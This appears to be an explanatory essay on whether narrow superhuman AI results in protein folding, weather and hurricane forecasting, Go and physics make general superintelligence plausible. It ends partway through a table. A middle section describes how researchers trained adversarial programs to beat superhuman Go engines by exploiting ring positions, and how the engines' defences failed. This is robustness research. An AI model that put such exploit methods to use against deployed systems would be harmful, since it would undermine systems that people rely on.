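# How many narrow superhuman AI successes would make general superhuman capability plausible

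## Narrow, general and superhuman: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have outperformed the best human experts, or the best conventional methods, in several fields. They did so first in board games, then in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and parts of physics. Most of these systems are narrow, meaning they do only one kind of work. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes, cannot forecast the weather or play chess. A machine that outperformed people in virtually every field would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). People disagree about how much closer the narrow results bring it.

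People tend to confuse two questions here. The first is how much successes in single fields raise the probability that AI can exceed humans in almost all fields. The second is how broad one system's successes must be before it can fairly be called "superhuman overall". Answering one question does not answer the other. A person could take a single striking result as strong evidence that general superhuman AI is attainable and still hold that no existing system deserves the label, or could set an exact threshold for the label, such as nine fields in ten, without having a view on whether a machine will ever reach it.

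### Why a raw count settles neither question

The problem with counting narrow superhuman successes is that the total depends on how fields are divided. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person. It has one success if arithmetic is a single field, but several if multiplication, long division, square roots and compound interest are counted separately, even though it does the same things either way.

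Calculators provide almost no evidence that general superhuman AI is possible. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true, and calculators would work equally well if general superhuman AI were impossible. Their circuits carry out rules that people had already written down in full, which doesn't help with tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

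A chess program can beat people by examining enormous numbers of continuations and ranking the resulting positions with a formula made for chess, which is useless for diagnosing a patient. This is a harder case because people need foresight and judgement to play well, so a machine that beats them might seem to have both. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, recounts how often narrow methods succeeded in the early decades of AI. Researchers built programs to refute claims that no machine could ever do some particular thing, each program working inside a small artificial world, and then found that the methods did not extend to harder problems. His example is proof by exhaustive search. With five axioms and one rule of inference, a program looking for a five-line proof has 3,125 combinations to try, but for a fifty-line proof it has about 8.9 × 10<sup>34</sup>, more than the fastest supercomputers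 could ever work through. By the late 1980s, he writes, a critic could fairly describe the field's history as limited successes in particular areas, each followed by failure to reach the broader goals it had seemed to bring closer.

So the method behind a success matters more than the number of successes. A single win by a method that works unchanged in other fields may be much better evidence about how AI will do in a new field than fifty wins by fifty unrelated, hand-built programs. Counting successes also leaves out failures, which matter in deciding whether to call a system generally superhuman. A system that was superhuman at a hundred board games would be credited with a hundred successes even if it couldn't write a letter.

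### Narrow and general systems

A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter and skills, such as protein structure prediction. A narrow system is built or trained for one domain and cannot work outside it. A general system can attempt tasks across many unrelated domains. Both terms describe the range of tasks a system can attempt, which is separate from how well it performs them.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) explicitly separates performance from generality, with one on each axis of a grid. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. The table gives the paper's thresholds and some of its examples, with the general systems as they stood in 2023.

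| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | crowdsourced human labour such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT and its rivals of the time |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI": none |
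| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | "Exceptional AGI": none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | ASI: none |

Above Level 1, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. AlphaFold is at Level 5 because it does its single task better than the world's leading scientists. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a top professional at Go, is at Level 4, which an earlier version of the paper called "Virtuoso". Morris and colleagues describe all these placements as approximate.

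The grid puts the calculator at Level 0 because it is not AI, although by performance alone it belongs at Level 5, since no human matches it at arithmetic. That placement depends on how the device works, which conflicts with the paper's first principle that definitions should focus on capabilities rather than processes. The placement agrees with common sense, which suggests that people who are unimpressed by the calculator are judging its method as well as its results.

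Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for how many tasks a system must perform to count as general. The general column covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A general system earns a level by reaching that level's threshold on most of these tasks, and it may do better on some. They mention a 90% rule as an example but do not adopt it. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also uneven and nobody denies them general intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that a system that passes "the majority" of a suitable test may count as general for practical purposes, which is a much weaker standard than "very high". They also leave open which tasks belong in the test and whether some should be compulsory. Since nobody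 can list every task that a general intelligence could do, they want examiners to keep adding tasks to the test. A claim to generality is easier to refute than to establish, because it is enough to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

### What the definitions of superintelligence demand

Older definitions express the breadth requirement with the word "all". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

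Unlike Good's "all", Bostrom's "virtually all" permits a few exceptions. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) quotes a looser wording from Bostrom, which describes intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks remarks that the definition needs its "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. But "many" is much weaker than "virtually all", so a system could meet the looser definition and fail the stricter one.

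Taken literally, "better than humans at everything" is also impossible. Perfect play at noughts and crosses leads to a draw, and any attentive adult can play perfectly, so no machine can do better. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky avoids this problem by grading performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal. He defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. This definition lets a superintelligence tie with humans only where nobody could improve on the result.

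### Better than whom

Each of these definitions needs a comparator, which is the person, group or method that a system has to beat. Changing the comparator can change the verdict even if the system stays the same. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives an example. OpenAI put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but a later re-examination of the score put the model at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

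The lowest standard in common use is the median adult. It suits tasks that nearly everyone performs, such as holding a conversation or following directions. It is a poor standard for specialised work because the median adult cannot play Go or read a scan at all, so Morris and colleagues measure against skilled adults instead. The newsletter essay has a tier for systems that beat the average expert at one well-defined, demanding task but lose to the best practitioners. Such a system can be very useful, but it is not superhuman in the sense of exceeding the best human performance.

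Good's definition and Level 5 of the grid both compare a system with the best individual human. This comparison is easiest to make in games, where players are ranked and the champion will usually agree to a match.

An expert with tools is harder to beat than one without, and also harder to define. A bookkeeper with a calculator is as good at arithmetic as the calculator, so the calculator is superior only if the bookkeeper can't use it. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human competitors should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features, since the car would replace that driver.

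The next standard of comparison is a large group of experts. Groups do most of the work in science and engineering, so a machine may surpass every individual chemist and still fall short of what the profession can do collectively.

Finally, when no person does the task by hand, the only sensible comparison is with the best non-AI method. Meteorologists forecast global weather by running physical simulations on supercomputers, so an AI forecast has to beat those simulations. Such a win is in one way more impressive than beating a human champion, because it is a win over human science and its machines together. But it is also less informative in one way, because it may only mean that one piece of software has replaced another.

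### Tens of thousands of experts and ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from another Google DeepMind group, uses the most demanding human comparison in the recent literature. It defines "AGI" as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" as one that outperforms large collectives of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper states that AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain.

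They say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years. The ASI should also work at least ten times faster, so it would have at most a year.

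The definition freezes the human group's technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their technology improves, so a standard that let them use whatever exists would keep rising. At the extreme, a human group could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 because they judge that ten years from that starting point would not be enough to do this. They also consider another definition, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it may set a much higher bar, since people working with AI might go on contributing far into the superhuman range.

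No one could stage the contest Genewein and colleagues describe, so their bar can only guide judgement. It does show how wide a range of ability the word "superhuman" covers. A system that works at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and their ASI. They accept that this would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, but they don't name it.

### Superhuman on average, and against an opponent looking for weaknesses

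Even once the comparator is settled, "better" can mean better on average or better every time. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has an Elo rating of about 3,700, while the human record is 2,882. But the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position that Stockfish scores as winning for White and that a human player recognises at a glance as a draw, because Black's position is sealed and White's extra pieces can accomplish nothing. One reply to the post says that such positions are rare, and that a fix has historically not added enough playing strength to justify the extra complexity. The flaw remains because it hardly affects Stockfish's average performance.

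A flaw matters more when an opponent can steer the game towards it. The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns to place stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. They then trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

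The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo's play rather than imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved up to the latest one, then gradually increased the amount of search that version used.

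The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. Wang and colleagues closed that loophole with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which exploits a deeper weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% through most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

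This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo was set to ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then used its strategy without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

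KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, after more than twice as much of this training. The second was a nine-round arms race in which victim and adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to check whether KataGo's original design caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three.

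| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
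| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences needed few resources to protect against any fixed attack, and they made new attacks less reliable and increased the resources needed to develop them. The win rate of the separately trained adversary in the table fell to 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. But no defended program was as hard to exploit as a human player, who needs only a short explanation to avoid the ring.

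KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who play ordinary good Go, but fails against one that has studied it. The researchers found the weakness by having an opponent practise at length against a frozen copy of the program, which no human champion has to face. But a strong amateur can exploit the weakness with a plan learned from game records, and a fixed program does not adapt after a loss or two, as a human champion would. How far the result extends beyond Go is less certain. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues lean towards the opposite view, that Go should have been one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because the legal moves are few, the programs' margin over humans is huge and the defenders knew which attack to expect.

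Whether average performance is an appropriate standard depends on the domain. It is a reasonable test for AlphaFold, averaged over the proteins that biologists care about, because proteins do not adapt to exploit a structure predictor's weaknesses. In financial trading, computer security and negotiation, opponents have a reason to look for such weaknesses. A claim to be superhuman in virtually all domains has to cover these as well, so a high average would not be enough to prove it.

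## Protein structure and weather: what specialised models surpassed

AI systems for protein structure prediction and weather forecasting have competed mostly against other software, because hardly anyone does either task without a computer. Their wins show how AI compares with humans only where people helped make the rival predictions.

### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment takes much longer. They must produce and purify enough of the protein, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and the attempt can fail at any stage. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, only 35% of human proteins had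 an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, when DeepMind applied AlphaFold to them in 2021. Many of those entries covered only part of the protein.

AlphaFold 2 (2020) takes an amino-acid sequence and returns positions for the protein's atoms. It also uses the sequences of related proteins. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation makes one bulkier, for instance, the protein may not work properly again until its neighbour becomes smaller. Biologists line up related sequences from many species in a "multiple sequence alignment", and paired changes in the alignment suggest which parts of the chain are in contact. A related protein whose structure is already known can help more directly, as a template.

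Researchers had used alignments and templates for years. DeepMind's advance was a neural network that extracted far more information from them. DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank. The network's main component, the Evoformer, passes information back and forth between the alignment and a grid that represents the relation between every pair of amino acids. Another component turns the result into atomic positions.

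### The blind contest of 2020

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have just solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before releasing the structure, so a program cannot succeed by having memorised the answer. Contestants typically have three weeks to send in predictions. Independent assessors then score the entries blind, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes.

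The organisers also choose difficult proteins. Some targets resemble no known structure, so predictors can't use templates for them. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that even targets with a template are mostly harder than a protein picked at random from recent additions to the archive.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one as closely as they can and measure how far each amino acid lies from its true position. The score is

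GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

where P<sub>1</sub> is the share of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the true position, P<sub>2</sub> the share within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that puts 68% of the chain within 1 ångström, 88% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of it within 8 scores 0.88.

*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's score on 96 targets as 0.88 ± 0.1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms along the protein's backbone, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The assessment calls this accuracy unprecedented. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's paper introducing the system, describes the rival approaches of the time as far short of experimental accuracy.

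At CASP, AlphaFold 2 beat research groups that used the best software they had. CASP distinguishes predictions that a program makes alone from those in which experts intervene, so the competitors included specialists with tools as well as unaided programs. In that sense, Morris and colleagues have grounds for ranking AlphaFold above the world's leading scientists. But it did not beat people at working out structures by eye, which nobody seriously attempts. It also could not have beaten the experimenters, because CASP scores predictions against their structures and even a perfect score would only mean complete agreement with them.

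### Predicting a shape without explaining how it forms

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein from its sequence. It does not explain how the protein folds into that shape, including which parts come together first, which forces drive them and why some chains misfold. News reports often said that AlphaFold had solved "the protein folding problem", but that problem includes both the final shape and the folding process.

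The older, physical line of research tried to answer both questions at once. If a computer could simulate the forces between all the atoms accurately enough, the simulated chain would fold as it does in a cell and reach its final shape. According to DeepMind's paper, this was difficult because the simulations need too much computation for even moderately large proteins, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate enough models of the physics are hard to build. *Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010 researchers had begun turning to statistical methods that use the evolutionary record and bypass the folding process.

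AlphaFold 2 won CASP by solving the part of the problem that the contest scores, and it did so by an easier route than the one human theorists had been trying. Biologists can use a correct structure however the program found it, but the route matters when the result is treated as evidence about scientific understanding in general, because CASP never tested whether a system could explain folding.

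### Complexes, moving parts and the need for experiments

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, such as other proteins, DNA or drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented the successor to AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. According to a later review, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the new model extends modelling to complexes that contain small molecules, ions, DNA and RNA as well as proteins, and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer.

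CASP has widened in the same direction. For CASP16, held in 2024, 56 experimental groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures as targets, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. The structures included protein complexes, RNA and DNA molecules, and proteins bound to small molecules. Two had rigid parts joined by flexible linkers, so no single shape would describe them fully.

Predicting the structure of a complex, unlike that of a single chain, requires knowing how many copies of each component it contains. Published benchmarks usually supply that number, but a biologist studying a new complex may not know it. The CASP16 organisers therefore first released 28 complexes without the copy numbers and asked contestants to predict both the numbers and the structure, according to *StoPred*. A method that does well when given the copy numbers may do worse without them, because a wrong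 count makes the whole model wrong.

There is some evidence that software built on AlphaFold 3 does well on complexes without help from experts. *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes* tested a modified version on nine CASP16 complexes. On two of them, it produced better models than any contestant had made without human intervention. It ranked in the top eight on six others and eleventh on the last, a very difficult target. These results are encouraging but weaker than a CASP win, because the researchers ran the test after the contest, used only nine complexes, and excluded entries in which experts had intervened from the ranking.

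RNA structure prediction seems to be at an earlier stage. The full title of *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* describes a range "from reliable local helices to speculative multimer assembly". This means methods could reliably predict short helices but were close to guessing how several RNA molecules fit together.

Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and a single predicted structure captures at most one of them. CASP's organisers introduced a pilot category for sets of alternative shapes in CASP15, alongside categories for RNA and for proteins bound to small molecules. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* notes that the assessors of that round were still trying out different software and measures for scoring all three. Without settled measures, it is hard to establish that a machine is superhuman at these tasks.

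Prediction has changed the purpose of experiments but has not replaced them. DeepMind's own paper on human proteins describes its predictions as structural hypotheses, and a hypothesis about a drug target still needs checking before a company spends years on it. Users also need to know when to trust a model. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) reports on a separate part of the contest that tested this. Contestants had to estimate the accuracy of predicted complexes, overall and at the surfaces where the components meet, and to pick the best models from large pools generated by AlphaFold 2. Such tests are useful because the software cannot always identify its own best answer.

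The claim that AlphaFold is superhuman is therefore strongest for predicting the shapes of single protein chains, where it beat all rivals in a blind test. Structure prediction also includes complexes, RNA and proteins that change shape, for which the evidence of superhuman performance is weaker.

### Weather models that learn from reconstructed weather

A conventional weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, then solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid covering the globe. Meteorologists widely regard the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best of this kind. For many years the centre's main single forecast was HRES, a high-resolution run. The centre also produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

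*GraphCast* (2022), from DeepMind, introduced a neural network that forecasts weather without the equations. Engineers trained the network to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, using ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF combined decades of observations with a physics model to reconstruct past weather everywhere on Earth, including places without measurements. To make a ten-day forecast, the network predicts six hours ahead and uses each result as the starting point for the next prediction. The forecast takes under a minute and covers hundreds of variables on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometres at the equator.

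GraphCast beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height a certain number of days ahead. Those 1,242 wins are far from independent. A model that predicts temperature well at one height will usually do so at the next height up, so the total, like the calculator's, depends on how finely the testers divide the subject. Winning on 90% of the targets still means that the advantage was not confined to a few favourable variables.

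GraphCast was trained to minimise average squared error, so it gives a single best guess without showing the alternatives. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, gives a range of possible outcomes. It is a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, and it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Repeating the process with different noise produces an ensemble that users can compare directly with ECMWF's.

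Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, made that comparison for air temperature over land in 2022. They tested an operational version of GenCast called WeatherGen and a newer Google model, WeatherNext 2. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])<sup>2</sup> dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most x, and y is the observed temperature. The bracketed term equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is lowest when the forecast puts nearly all its probability close to y, and it penalises a confident miss more than a cautious one.

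For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherGen's score was 17% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% better. But weather services usually correct a model's known errors statistically before issuing a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction of this kind to the ECMWF ensemble, its score improved by 14%, which is over half of WeatherNext 2's advantage and most of WeatherGen's. Both AI models stay ahead of the corrected ensemble, but by much less than they lead the raw physics forecast.

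The AI models also still depend on the physics-based models they outperform. They learned from past weather that a physics model had reconstructed, and most start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics-based system produces from observations. Developers have only recently begun to build models that forecast directly from observations.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

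Average accuracy can hide failures on the days that matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for events more extreme than anything in the models' training data. For each square of the global grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the training years, 1979 to 2017, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of those records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares at once.

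Across all days, most of the AI models Zhang and colleagues tested, including GraphCast, beat HRES. But on record-breaking days, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. HRES can predict unprecedented heat more easily because the equations of motion apply whether or not such heat has occurred before.

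Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that much of this apparently serious limit on what the AI models had learned comes from comparing unlike forecasts. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 60% chance of being 32 °C and a 40% chance of being 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 36 °C, which matches neither outcome and is below the record. A single physics run such as HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 42 °C.

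Averaging explains why GraphCast and its rivals predict too few records, but it cannot fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the days when records fell. In the example, the average forecast misses a 42 °C day by 6 degrees. A physics run that produces one of the two outcomes at random, with the right odds, is exactly right about that day 40% of the time and 10 degrees off otherwise, a root-mean-square error of 7.7 degrees. Such a run should do worse than the average forecast, yet HRES did better. Either HRES had additional information about these events or it tends to run hotter on such days. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time, which fits either explanation.

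Their stronger argument is a new test that compares ensembles with each other, so both sides issue the same type of forecast. For record heat they used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a record a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The table gives results for 2022, scored against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather.

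| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (GenCast) | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

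The last column should be close to 1. The raw physics ensemble predicted too few records, while the statistical correction made it predict too many. Only the AI ensembles got the frequency about right. During the July 2022 heatwave, London's temperature exceeded all 50 ECMWF forecasts made 12 and 36 hours ahead, but the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

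This result depends considerably on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis both reconstruct the weather of 2022, but they differ on where records were broken. ERA5 has 622,799 cases and the operational analysis 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI advantage became inconsistent, and on one measure the physics ensemble was better at predicting records at midnight Greenwich time. They then scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, although WeatherNext 2's improvement for records was only 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days ahead.

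Zhang and colleagues' finding probably still holds for the older models they tested, but it no longer supports the general claim that physics-based models forecast unprecedented heat better than AI. The reply by Wessel and colleagues covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its ensemble. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out trouble extrapolating beyond past weather, and that the question remains open for extreme rainfall and tropical cyclones. The comparison has not been repeated for cold and wind, which Zhang and colleagues also tested.

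### Hurricanes, where people are the comparator

In tropical cyclone forecasting, named specialists and models predict the same quantities, and an official body checks both. Every six hours during a storm, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) consult many models and issue an official forecast of where the storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will blow, up to five days ahead. After the season, the NHC compares each forecast with its final reconstruction of the storm.

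*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in its operations. It compares forecasts made at the same times for the same storms, and includes only guidance available to forecasters before their deadline. Each pair in the table gives the average error of the official forecast, then that of Google DeepMind's model. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

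| Hours ahead | Track, Atlantic | Track, eastern Pacific | Wind, Atlantic | Wind, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

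Whether DeepMind's model is superhuman at hurricane forecasting depends on whether one measures storm track or wind speed. It was clearly better than the specialists at predicting where storms would go. Its Atlantic track errors were 15 to 18% smaller between one and three days ahead, so the report's phrase "slightly outperformed" seems to understate the difference. In the eastern Pacific, the advantage grew with lead time and reached 27% at four days. The model's wind speed forecasts were worse than the specialists' at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and about as good in the Atlantic.

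These samples are small. The five-day comparison in the Atlantic uses only 59 forecasts, many of them successive forecasts for the same storm, and it omits the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. A few unusual storms could shift the figures. At five days, the specialists did better in the Atlantic and the model did better in the Pacific.

Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The NHC's figures support this for one important rival, ECMWF's physics model. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model had an average track error of 66.5 nautical miles at 72 hours, while ECMWF's had an error of 65.2 at 48 hours. DeepMind's lead over the human forecasters was much smaller, at about nine hours. Interpolating between the published values puts the forecasters' error at 66.5 nautical miles at about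 63 hours.

Other AI models have been more uneven. ECMWF's AI model beat its physics-based counterpart on track in the 2025 season, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. In August 2026 ECMWF added a correction to its single forecast that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when tested on 2025 storms, but it had not yet done the same for the AI ensemble. A model can therefore be among the world's best at one part of a forecast and useless at another.

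The only figures for 2026 are interim ones that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled up to 6 September. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and the best came from HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases. The Atlantic will add little to this evidence, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms and one hurricane among them for the whole season there.

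The specialists also aim for consistency between forecasts, which the error figures don't measure. A model can swing from one forecast to the next, but officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. The NHC therefore prefers to move its forecast gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped much more than the official ones, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. If the NHC aimed only at the lowest average error, its specialists would presumably close some of the gap.

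Between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts also caught more episodes of rapid intensification than the model guidance that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. In these most dangerous cases, a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day, leaving people on the coast little time to react. DeepMind's model was not yet available for most of that period, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the older models than about DeepMind's.

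The specialists could see the AI forecasts, so the contest was never strictly between people and AI. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, says that the centre began using AI models in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended guidance in 2026. For much of 2025, DeepMind's model therefore produced better track forecasts than experts who could see its output. That is a harder test than beating experts without it, though a National Weather Service interview describes the season as experimental, with forecasters still learning how far to trust the new tools. As they rely on the model more, they will repeat more of its errors, and the official forecast will become a less useful measure of what people can do without it.

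## Physics: from specialised tools to general models

AI systems have produced notable results in several parts of physics. Some came from tools built for one job, like AlphaFold and the weather models, and others from general language models, which learn mainly from text and can attempt almost any question someone can write down. The table lists four of these results.

| Result | Task | Method | Comparator | Check |
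|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma control, 2022 | hold a fusion plasma in a chosen shape | neural network trained in a simulator | engineers' control software | runs on a real machine |
| Detector design, 2025 | design a more sensitive gravitational-wave detector | numerical search with a simulator | leading human design | simulation only |
| Gluon formula, 2026 | find a general formula for a particle interaction | general language models working with physicists | specialists in the field, without a contest | hand calculation and known identities |
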